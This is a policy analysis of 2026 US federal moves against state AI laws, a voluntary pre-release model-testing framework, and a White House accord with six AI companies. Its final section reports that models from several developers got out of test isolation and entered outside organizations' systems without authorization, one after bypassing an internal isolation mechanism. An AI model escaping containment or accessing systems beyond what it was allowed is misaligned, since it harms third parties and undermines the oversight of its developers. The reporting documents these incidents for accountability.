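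The first objection would reach well beyond AI. Federal employment law has recognized disparate impact claims since *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), so if a state violates the Constitution by requiring companies to avoid disparate impact, Congress may have violated it too. Bullock, who thinks the Colorado act was a bad law, adds that it covered only differential treatment or impact that was already "unlawful". The objection to the diversity exemption has better support, because the Supreme Court has become much more hostile to racial preferences since it struck down race-conscious university admissions in 2023. But Colorado could answer that exempting conduct from one statute does not make it legal under others.

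No judge has ruled on any of this. On the day the department moved to intervene, it joined xAI and Weiser in asking the court to pause the case because legislators might soon replace the act. In the motion, quoted by StateScoop, Weiser said he did not intend to enforce the act "or any legislation replacing or amending" it until the state had finished writing rules. Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung granted the request three days later. His order bars Colorado from investigating or penalizing alleged violations that occur before the fifteenth day after a ruling on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026).

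The replacement law that Polis signed in May dropped the duty of care against algorithmic discrimination, which EPIC noted may make some or all of xAI's claims moot. But the suit is still pending, and xAI has 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules to seek an injunction and, if necessary, amend its complaint, according to the National Law Review. In late October the rules were still an interim draft. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that the final version would appear only shortly before the new duties begin on January 1, 2027. The pause could therefore keep Colorado from enforcing the law for some time after that date.

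The administration can fairly call the case a partial success, since Colorado dropped the provisions Trump had singled out and agreed not to enforce the old act in the meantime. The National Law Review attributed the push for new legislation partly to pressure from Washington. But Colorado politicians had wanted to change the act since 2024 and had already postponed it once. Polis disliked it so much that he supported federal preemption of every state's AI laws to get rid of it. So the suit probably affected the timing more than the result. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported that in July 2026, two months after the repeal, an administration proposal against ideological bias in state AI laws still mentioned the Colorado ban.

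The Colorado case appears to be the only one that the Justice Department has brought or joined against a state AI law. In June, an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), found no sign that the White House had carried out its threat to take a state to court. The story overlooked the department's April intervention in the Colorado case, but the department had not filed a suit of its own.

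About nine months after Trump created the task force solely to sue states, Attorney General Todd Blanche folded it into a new Super Intelligence Task Force in an internal memo of October 13, according to *US Justice Department sets up AI task force* (Stanciuc, 2026). Trump had ordered agencies in September to use the term "super intelligence" for AI in official documents. The department can still sue states, but the new group also pursues foreign states, criminal gangs, and people or companies that use AI for fraud. On December 3 the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance that prosecutors will use to judge compliance programs at companies that develop, deploy or use AI.

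### Interstate commerce, federal regulations and free speech

A challenge to the frontier laws of California, New York or Illinois would need different arguments from those used in Colorado, because their laws don't concern race or sex. The order first suggests that some state laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce among the states, and courts have long inferred that states may not discriminate against that commerce or burden it too heavily, even when Congress has passed no law. Lawyers call this inference the dormant commerce clause.

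The leading recent case is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs confined in very small spaces, wherever the farm was, and nearly all the affected farms were in other states. The Supreme Court upheld the ban. It rejected the argument that a state law is almost always invalid if its practical effect is to control business elsewhere. That argument resembles Trump's complaint about states that regulate beyond their borders. Bullock reads the majority opinion as protecting most state laws that do not purposely favor local businesses. The frontier laws apply to large developers in any state, and many of them are based in California.

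Supporters of the commerce argument, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, prefer *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), which lets a court strike down an even-handed law if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. This test survived *Ross*. Six of the nine justices wanted to keep it in some form, and five thought the pork producers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden. A government lawyer could argue that models reach every state at once and that developers cannot comply with fifty sets of rules.

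Bullock answers that the laws at issue would still survive the test. In *Pike*, Arizona was protecting the reputation of its cantaloupe growers, and the Court distinguished that interest from safety regulation. To rule against New York, a judge would have to decide that the RAISE Act's safety benefits are too small, when the state's legislators had already decided otherwise. The burden is also modest so far, since the three frontier laws share a template and largely require documents that leading developers already write. The argument against the laws would become stronger if states began to impose conflicting requirements.

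The order also tells the Justice Department to challenge state laws that "are preempted by existing Federal regulations". Few such regulations concern AI, and a policy announced by a president does not count as one. Bullock adds that a company facing high costs from a preempted state law could have sued without waiting for the government. When he wrote in December 2025, he knew of no such suit against the most prominent state AI laws. xAI sued Colorado four months later, but it based its case on constitutional rights.

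Free speech may be the most promising ground for a challenge, although the order raises it only in the instructions for the Commerce Department's list. The frontier laws largely require disclosure, and the First Amendment limits what a state can make a company say. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The court saw this as forcing companies to give opinions on controversial subjects. Courts are much more lenient when states require plain factual statements in commerce, and a state would argue that incident reports and testing summaries are statements of this kind. A developer might reply that its judgment of what counts as a catastrophic danger is an opinion. Such a challenge could strike down particular publication duties,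 but it would be less useful against confidential reports to a state agency or whistleblower protections.

### The FCC and the FTC

Trump also assigned two commissions to look for federal rules that could override state ones. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone, broadcasting and internet networks, was to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. The likely targets were SB 53 and the RAISE Act, and a valid standard would have been the order's most direct threat to them.

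The difficulty is that the Communications Act lets the FCC regulate telecommunications services, and an AI model is not one. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), a federal appeals court held that the commission cannot preempt the states where it has no power to regulate. FCC Chairman Brendan Carr had said in 2025 that the agency was "taking a look" at whether the act might cover AI. In a paper that Bullock quotes, Lawrence Spiwak, who supports preemption, concluded that trying to stretch the act that far would be "a Quixotic exercise in futility". Courts have also become less willing to find large new powers in old statutes.

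The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had until March 11, 2026 to issue a policy statement on how the law against deceptive business practices applies to AI models. The statement had to explain when that law preempts state requirements to alter a model's truthful outputs. The administration argues that a company ordered to correct for group differences may give customers false answers, and that a state cannot require what federal law forbids.

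Bullock doubts that any state law orders companies to deceive their customers, though such a law would be an ordinary case of conflict preemption. Under FTC precedent, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something material, so a company that adjusts an output can avoid deception by disclosing the change. Colorado's original act did not require false outputs, and it required extensive disclosure. Bullock also found no case in which the FTC had used its deception authority to preempt a state civil rights or consumer protection law. A policy statement would not displace state law in any event. It would give companies and the Justice Department an argument to make in court, and a later commission could withdraw it.

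Neither commission had displaced a state AI law by December 2026.

### The threat to withhold money

The order revived, in a harsher form, the broadband condition that senators had removed in July. In June 2025 the Commerce Department had restructured the BEAD program and withdrawn approval for "non-deployment" spending, meaning state plans to use the money for anything other than building networks. The amount affected was estimated at more than $21 billion. Trump told the department to make any state with a law on its "onerous" list ineligible for those funds, as far as federal law allows. Cruz's final version would have been authorized by Congress and applied only to states that accepted new money. Under the order, a state could lose funds from a program Congress had already approved, even if it had never agreed to such a condition.

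This makes the administration's legal case harder. Congress can attach conditions to grants, but under *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987) it must state them clearly and they must relate to the purpose of the spending. An agency can add conditions only if Congress has authorized it to. Trump tried to establish the connection to broadband by requiring the department's notice to describe how fragmented state AI rules threaten broadband construction and the applications that need fast networks. Bullock finds this argument hard to take seriously, since a law that makes AI companies publish safety plans has no obvious effect on laying cable.

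States have won a similar case. The Transportation Department had added a term to its grant agreements requiring recipients to help enforce federal immigration law. In November 2025, a federal district court in Rhode Island held that the department had exceeded its authority under the grant statutes, acted arbitrarily and violated the Constitution's limits on federal spending conditions.

Broadband money would be harder to recover. Congress exempted BEAD decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, so states could not easily use the claim of arbitrary action that succeeded in Rhode Island. It also told courts hearing suits under the BEAD statute to uphold the program's decisions unless a decision resulted from something like corruption, fraud or misconduct. States could try to avoid that standard by arguing that the department acted entirely outside the statute, but courts seldom accept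 that argument. Bullock thinks states would have at least a decent chance but does not predict a winner.

A second instruction directed every federal agency to review its discretionary grants and decide whether it could refuse them to states with AI laws that conflict with the order, or require those states to promise not to enforce the laws while they receive the money. The order set no deadline for this review. The federal government gives states and localities about $1 trillion a year, more than a quarter of it in discretionary grants. The agencies' powers differ from one grant to another, so courts might uphold the condition for some grants and reject it for others.

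Bullock thought the order's funding provisions were the part most likely to affect state legislation, because the prospect of losing money for several years could deter legislators even if their state would eventually win in court. By mid-June 2026, the Associated Press had found no indication that the White House had withheld any funding. States had introduced more AI bills in 2026 than the year before, including bills from Republicans, according to Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit with industry members. The Illinois frontier bill passed almost unanimously, and its sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, dismissed the threat, saying "we're pretty independent". Some poorer states may have dropped bills without saying why, which a count of introduced bills would miss. But the threat did not stop the large states that regulate frontier developers, much as Cochrane and Fitzhenry had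 predicted for the Senate's version.

### The recommendation to Congress

Finally, the order directed the president's advisers on AI and on science to recommend legislation for a federal framework that would preempt state AI laws in conflict with the order's policy. Congress had twice failed to pass such preemption. The advisers could not propose to preempt otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, on data centers and computing infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms), or on a state's own purchase and use of AI. These exemptions applied only to the recommendation. The order did not bar the Justice Department from suing over a child safety law or an agency from withholding a grant because of one, although the White House said it would not target laws that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud.

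The White House published the recommendation in March 2026 as a "national policy framework", a set of principles for legislators to turn into a bill. The framework recommends that Congress preempt state laws that impose undue burdens. In particular, it would bar states from regulating AI development, on the ground that development is inherently interstate and affects national security and foreign policy. It would also bar states from penalizing developers for what other people unlawfully do with their models. States would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children, their zoning powers over data centers, and control over their own use of AI.

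The ban on regulating development would probably displace the core of the frontier laws, since SB 53 and its successors regulate how developers test and secure models. The framework would impose few binding duties on developers in their place. It calls on Congress to ensure that national security agencies have the technical capacity to understand frontier models and plan for their dangers, in consultation with the companies, and it opposes creating a new federal AI regulator. The new federal protections it proposes mainly concern children, creators' rights and free speech. Under this plan, large developers would lose their state-law duty to publish and follow a safety framework, with no federal duty to replace it.

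A statute along these lines could displace the state laws as soon as it took effect, without a separate lawsuit against each state. But the recommendation has no legal force, and Bullock had predicted before it appeared that Congress would most likely not enact it. In June, a bipartisan House draft that included preemption drew what the Associated Press called "withering criticism" from leading members of both parties.

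## The June 2026 order and the unpublished testing framework

The legislation that the White House recommended in March 2026 would have placed few duties on frontier developers. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that it said could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The company restricted Mythos to selected partners, and OpenAI soon offered a similar model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, on much the same terms. According to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, federal agencies rushed to get access to Mythos. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, raised the idea of licensing AI models much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines.

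The order Trump signed on June 2 lets developers show the government their most capable hacking models before releasing them, but does not require them to.

### The testing procedure

Most of the White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, concerns the government's own computers and the criminal use of AI. Agencies had 30 days to start strengthening their networks. The Treasury had the same time to form a clearinghouse in which agencies, AI companies and infrastructure operators would look for software flaws and distribute fixes. One section covers the testing of new models and gave officials 60 days, until August 1, to set up a procedure.

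Trump first told three agencies to build a classified benchmark, a set of tests of a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". They were the Treasury; the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign communications and protects classified networks; and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks. The benchmark doesn't cover biological weapons or a model's escape from human control, although Biden's order and the state frontier laws address both.

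Officials then had to set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes that determination after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. The wording does not make clear whether the director only sets the threshold or also rules on each model. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) interprets it as including both.

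Biden's order and the state laws set their thresholds in computing operations, which a developer can estimate before training starts. Under Trump's order, a developer has to ask the government whether an unreleased model is covered, and officials share their assessments "as appropriate". This approach fits the danger more closely, because a computing threshold would miss a modest model trained specially for hacking, which could do more damage than a much larger general one.

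If the model is covered, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The period ends when those partners get the model, though news reports often described it as a month's access before public release. The order sets no limit on how long the partners may have the model before everyone else does. The developer and the government choose the partners together. The purpose is to strengthen critical infrastructure, so a bank or a utility, for example, might repair its systems before attackers could use the same model.

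The order does not tell officials what to do if they find a model too dangerous to release. It gives them no power to delay the release or penalize a company that does not participate, and it does not require them to publish results. The order also leaves state law unchanged, so a developer that shows a model to the NSA must still publish the transparency report required by California's SB 53. But if an access agreement barred a company from disclosing something about its model, the company might invoke SB 53's exception for conflicting federal contracts to withhold that information.

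The section's last sentence provides that nothing "in this section" authorizes a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. This is narrower than the ban on licensing that many accounts describe, because an agency that can require a license under another law keeps that power. The order's general provisions also expressly preserve agencies' existing authority. The distinction mattered ten days later, when the Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models.

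### How 90 days became 30

Officials had argued for weeks about who should do the testing. In May CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. It already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, which the administration had renegotiated to fit its own policies, according to the Miami Herald. The announcement then disappeared from NIST's website, according to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*. A Washington Post story by Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku, *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway*, described a plan to give intelligence agencies a larger role in evaluating models. The plan set national security aides against Commerce Department officials in what one person called a "knife fight".

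The national security side largely won. The order gives the Commerce Department, acting through the director of NIST, only a consulting role, and it does not name CAISI. According to Defense One, the reference to NIST was added late and did not appear in a draft that leaked in May.

CSIS questioned why the Treasury should run the clearinghouse when most of the government's technical expertise is in other departments. It also saw the consulting role of White House chief of staff Susie Wiles as a sign that political judgment might outrank technical judgment in deciding which models are covered. The order's text gives limited support for that worry. Wiles is to be consulted through the national cyber director, and she is not among the people the NSA director must consult about the threshold.

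Trump had been due to sign an earlier version of the order, which provided for 90 days of government access, on May 21 with technology executives present. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it began, when some of the executives were already flying to Washington. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and did not want to endanger the American lead over China. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, trace the reversal to a call that morning from David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. Sacks reportedly relayed an industry fear that voluntary review would become licensing.

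Accounts conflict over who else intervened. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that Elon Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg both spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. According to The Standard's *Who killed Trump's AI order?*, Musk replied that Trump had spoken to him only after declining to sign, and Meta gave a similar account of Zuckerberg's call.

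Technology companies had pressed for 14 days instead of 90, The Standard noted, but not all of them wanted to stop the order. Executives at several of the largest AI companies told the White House that it could not postpone an order forever while their models grew more powerful, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. Some of the president's supporters, including Steve Bannon and more than 60 allies, had gone much further and urged Trump to make testing mandatory.

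Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, revived the draft over the following days. Trump approved it on the night of June 1, after a meeting that Sacks joined by phone. Sacks had secured the shorter period and kept the scheme voluntary while others pushed to make it compulsory, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), but little else in the text changed.

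There were practical reasons to shorten the period. Frazier and Rozenshtein doubted that CAISI could review everything that might queue up in 90 days, citing a recent three-month stretch in which companies released six models. But according to WIRED, Trump settled on 30 days because enough of the industry would accept it. That doesn't show that 30 days is long enough to find and repair serious flaws.

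Before the order was revived, Frazier and Rozenshtein concluded that stability would have to come from Congress, because a few phone calls had stopped an order that required nothing of companies. Trump signed nearly the same text a week later, so the outcome was less bleak than their example suggested. Their argument still holds, because he could withdraw the order after another call.

### CAISI stops publishing

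Before June, outsiders could read some of the government's test results. CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, on May 1. A week after Trump signed the order, The Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in CAISI.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, responded to reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings. In a June 26 letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, he praised the NSA's expertise and supported its work on AI. But he asked them to let CAISI continue its own work and publish it "to the extent possible" (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He argued mainly that CAISI's public reports on DeepSeek had identified security flaws that American developers and businesses needed to know about, and that outside researchers build on such findings.

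CSIS expected the order to change little about how developers deal with the government, because most leading developers had already agreed to testing by CAISI. If that is right, the larger change since June has been in who sees the results. CAISI's agreements give the government a civilian tester that already has relationships with developers, but under the order the NSA decides which models matter. Neither the agreements nor the order requires anyone to publish the test results.

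### What companies saw in August

On August 3 a White House official said that the voluntary framework, which sets out how companies and the government would work together, had been complete by the deadline. The framework is unclassified, unlike the benchmark and threshold, but the official told Axios that the White House wouldn't necessarily "broadcast" it to everyone (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft.

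The next day, staff from more than ten companies, including Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and the three that had seen the draft, reviewed the framework at the White House, according to a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai by 高 (2026), *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*. The participants were still discussing whether they needed another meeting to settle details, so "complete" may have been an overstatement. Axios reported in *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) that companies without an invitation were told nothing officially and that the administration had no plan to publish the text.

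Outsiders therefore know about the framework only from unnamed people briefed on the meetings. The fullest account, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of August 4, describes a covered frontier model as one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk". The order, by contrast, mentions only cyber capability and does not distinguish between open and closed models. The framework could thus cover dangers other than hacking, but it leaves out developers of open models.

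That class consists of companies that publish their models' weights, which lets anyone download, run and modify the models. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that three people familiar with the policy confirmed the exemption. According to *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026), officials told the companies that the framework might later cover open-weight models.

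The exemption is hard to justify on safety grounds alone. A company can withdraw a closed model or restrict its users if testers find a problem after release, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Testing before release is therefore more valuable for an open model of the same ability. In the administration's favor, open models were still behind the best closed ones, and many of the strongest came from Chinese companies with little reason to cooperate. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for two of them (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026).

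Open developers disagreed about whether the exemption helps them. Some expected to gain from avoiding a month's delay, but others feared that customers would prefer closed models that appeared to have government approval (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*).

During the 30 days, the government would hold a model in a high-security environment and keep detailed logs of who used it. Axios also reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models". Nolan took this to mean the developer's own staff, though the phrase could also refer to government employees. If Nolan is right, the framework would restrict a company's internal use of a new model before release, which the state frontier laws do not do directly.

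Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. Tests on a nearly finished model show more accurately what the public will receive, but they leave the developer less time to fix serious problems. Officials from several agencies would review the models, and the accounts do not identify a single office with final responsibility. Nor do they specify which trusted partners would get early access, or whether these could include allied governments.

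*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition of groups from the left and right called on the White House in September to publish the framework. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House was still withholding it on September 10. As of August, the White House also had not said when companies would start using it. Outsiders can't tell whether a model has gone through the procedure unless the developer or the government discloses it.

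### Speed, expertise and secrecy

Speed is the best argument for this approach. Officials produced the framework in two months, whereas Biden's Commerce Department never finished its reporting rule. The NSA can also replace a benchmark without public notice or a new vote in Congress, which matters because a new model can make last year's hardest hacking test easy.

Supporters also point to the government's classified expertise. NSA staff know about software flaws and foreign attack methods that they cannot share with an outside auditor, and a published test could show attackers which abilities to look for. This is a good reason to involve the NSA, but it does little to justify making participation voluntary, because Congress could require companies to submit models to the same testers.

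Confidentiality may also make companies more willing to cooperate. An unreleased frontier model is among the most valuable things its developer owns, and the order promises to protect intellectual property and limit use and disclosure. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* contrasts this cooperation with Biden's "top-down regulatory approach".

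Frazier and Rozenshtein supported the May draft on more modest grounds. They argued that officials would seek access to dangerous models anyway, and that without a settled procedure they would get it privately, on terms that varied by case. A voluntary process would at least let companies know what to expect and let defenders start repairs before a release.

The secrecy weakens that case. The government has good reason to hide test questions and model weights, but it could publish who may submit a model, how long a review lasts and what happens afterward. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected, "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work," as Nolan reported. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who co-sponsored a bill for federal oversight, argued that the work belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned". Adam Thierer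 of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors light regulation, complained of a "de facto licensing regime" concocted behind closed doors. Neither Thierer, who wants fewer rules, nor Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable ones, can check whether the framework contains what they fear.

Secrecy also affects competition, because companies that have read the rules can plan a launch around them while smaller rivals have to guess what they require. Frazier and Rozenshtein warned that choosing trusted partners would let officials favor some companies over others, since a bank or security company outside the group would have less time to prepare for new attacks. The order denies outsiders any right to sue over it and provides no appeal for a developer that thinks the NSA has misjudged its model.

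In principle, a company in that position can leave the scheme. But this freedom puts companies that cooperate at a disadvantage, because they may release their models later than companies that do not take part. A reckless company can avoid the scheme altogether.

### How voluntary the testing is

Two events in June cast doubt on the freedom to decline. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its new models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic disabled both models entirely. The government did not publish the directive, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026).

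Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick later withdrew the controls, announcing that "a license is no longer required" to export the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The licensing requirement had taken two models off the market within weeks of an order that many people read as forbidding such requirements. The order's last sentence did not prevent this because Lutnick's department was using export law.

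Two White House offices also asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6, the first time the government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for a month. The model launched on June 26 with about 20 companies, whose participation the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI wrote only that it had shared the companies' participation with the government, and that it called the arrangement voluntary.

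By July 8 the administration had lifted the limits. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that day that a White House official denied having given OpenAI a "green light", saying the company did not need one. The law did not require one, but OpenAI had said that a staggered launch was not its preferred way to release a model, and it had just seen what happened to Anthropic's model. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Yicai that companies cannot realistically refuse once the White House considers a model a national security risk.

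The government also has power as a large customer, and its dispute with Anthropic earlier in the year shows how far officials may try to take that power. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were only contractual, because the company could not see how the Pentagon used Claude or block a use through the software.

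In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every AI contract permit "any lawful use". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous killing and surveillance. It considered Claude too unreliable for autonomous killing, and thought existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in surveillance. On February 24 Hegseth gave the company three days to comply. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to keep untrustworthy suppliers out of sensitive systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were inconsistent, since Hegseth would be treating Anthropic as a danger to national security in one case and as essential to it in the other.

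Anthropic refused. On February 27 Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. The Pentagon then issued formal designations under two procurement statutes, which Anthropic had to challenge in separate courts, according to its appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026).

On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on almost all its claims. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had given it no proper chance to respond beforehand. The government's only written rationale was a four-page memo, which officials produced after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify. The government had also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin accepted that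 the Pentagon could choose its own suppliers, but not that it could try to stop everyone else from doing business with a critic.

The federal appeals court in Washington had been more sympathetic to the government from the start. In April it refused to suspend the designation before it, weighing the Pentagon's wartime needs against "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", MeriTalk reported. On September 25 it upheld that designation 2–1. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing national security work, according to Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. The majority also rejected the retaliation claim, according to Reuters' *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*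 (2026). Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering options including review by the full appeals court.

Together the rulings let the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and keep it out of defense work, but blocked Trump's government-wide ban and the ban on contractors' other dealings with Anthropic. Even that narrower power is considerable. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, many times the value of the disputed contract. Katsas's reasoning could also apply to other companies, because every developer of a closed model controls how that model behaves.

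The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon was about how the Pentagon could use Claude, not about testing, so it is only indirect evidence about the framework. The dispute also shows that a company can refuse the government and survive. Officials kept negotiating with Anthropic after blacklisting it, later discussed working with it on Mythos, and invited it to the August meeting. A smaller company without a model the government badly wanted would be in a weaker position.

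After the June export directive, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", according to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). Such a statute would give officials more power over a launch than Trump's order does, and could let developers contest a decision to block one.

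## The September 2026 accord between the White House and six AI companies

The framework officials completed in August covers the last weeks before a model's release. During the summer, however, several models broke into outside computer systems while their developers were testing them. On September 29, 2026, after a lunch at the White House, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a short document about how a company should control its models from training onward.

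*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the signers as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, Elon Musk for xAI (now part of SpaceX) and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave a keynote at the company's developer conference that day. All the companies except xAI had also signed Biden's 2023 commitments. Microsoft and Amazon signed those commitments but not the 2026 accord.

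### The summer's break-ins

*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) attributes the latest push for safety measures to a breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts other developers' models and data. An OpenAI model got into the company's systems. In August, OpenAI disclosed that the model had bypassed an internal mechanism meant to isolate it from the web, according to *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026).

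Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models entered other organizations' systems without authorization. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded in a September assessment that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but found no attempt at concealment. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests. In all, four of the six signatories had incidents of this kind.

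Several developers were already asking for rules. In June, OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework that would codify recent and pending state laws (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). In mid-September, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft called for safety measures, while critics warned that regulation could stifle innovation (Revell, 2026, *Top AI companies call for safety measures*). Amodei wanted the whole industry to slow down. Huang did not believe AI threatened humanity's existence, but he said in an interview a week before the signing that if companies could not contain their models, "we have to shut the labs down" (Dellinger, 2026, *Jensen Huang Says if AI Companies Can't Contain Their Models*).

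Trump had resisted calls for new safety rules. He called the accord "morally binding" the same day an objection in the Senate blocked an AI bill.

### The text

News reports use two names for the document. The Indian news agency ANI's story *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (webindia123, 2026) gives its title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) and Deutscher call it the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The reports almost certainly describe one document, because the date, signatories, four main provisions and passage about future laws all match. Trump's order on the term "Super Intelligence" dates from the same day, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

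The text fills one page, with the signatures on a second. It starts from the principle that each company is responsible for developing its own technology safely, then describes four "layers of controls and audits" that a company training and deploying frontier models should have.

The first layer is internal controls. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as their developers intend) during both training and deployment. The accord names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats as areas to watch, and says companies should ensure their models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", which had happened over the summer. The accord is broader here than Trump's June order, whose benchmark covers only hacking.

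In the second layer, an internal team checks that the controls, monitoring and detection are working and that the company fixes any problems. In the third, an independent external auditor or evaluator checks the same things. In the fourth, an independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the people running the controls and from the internal and external reviewers, and makes sure the company deals with what they find.

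Under the accord, an outside auditor assesses whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what they are intended to do. An auditor could therefore approve weak controls because they worked as designed. The accord does not list capabilities that a company must test for or set a limit on acceptable risk. The companies agreed to meet regularly to write standards and best practices, which might eventually fill these gaps.

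American companies listed on a stock exchange similarly have an outside auditor and an independent audit committee for their accounts. But the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 defines who counts as independent, stops auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, and created a body that inspects the auditors. Congress passed it after the collapse of Enron, which had an audit committee and a prestigious auditor, Arthur Andersen. In 2000, Andersen earned more from Enron for other services than for the audit. The accord calls both the auditor and the committee "independent" without defining the word, so a company could hire an evaluator that depends on it for most of its income.

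The independence of a board committee also depends on who elects the board. Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, so if a committee there tried to stop a model, he could vote its members out at the next election of directors.

The accord uses the word "should" for the four layers, though some accounts make it sound compulsory. The ANI story, for example, reports that it "mandates" them. Near the end, the signers leave room for legislation: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." They then write that the controls and audits are critical whether or not the law requires them, and that "each of our companies are committed to doing this".

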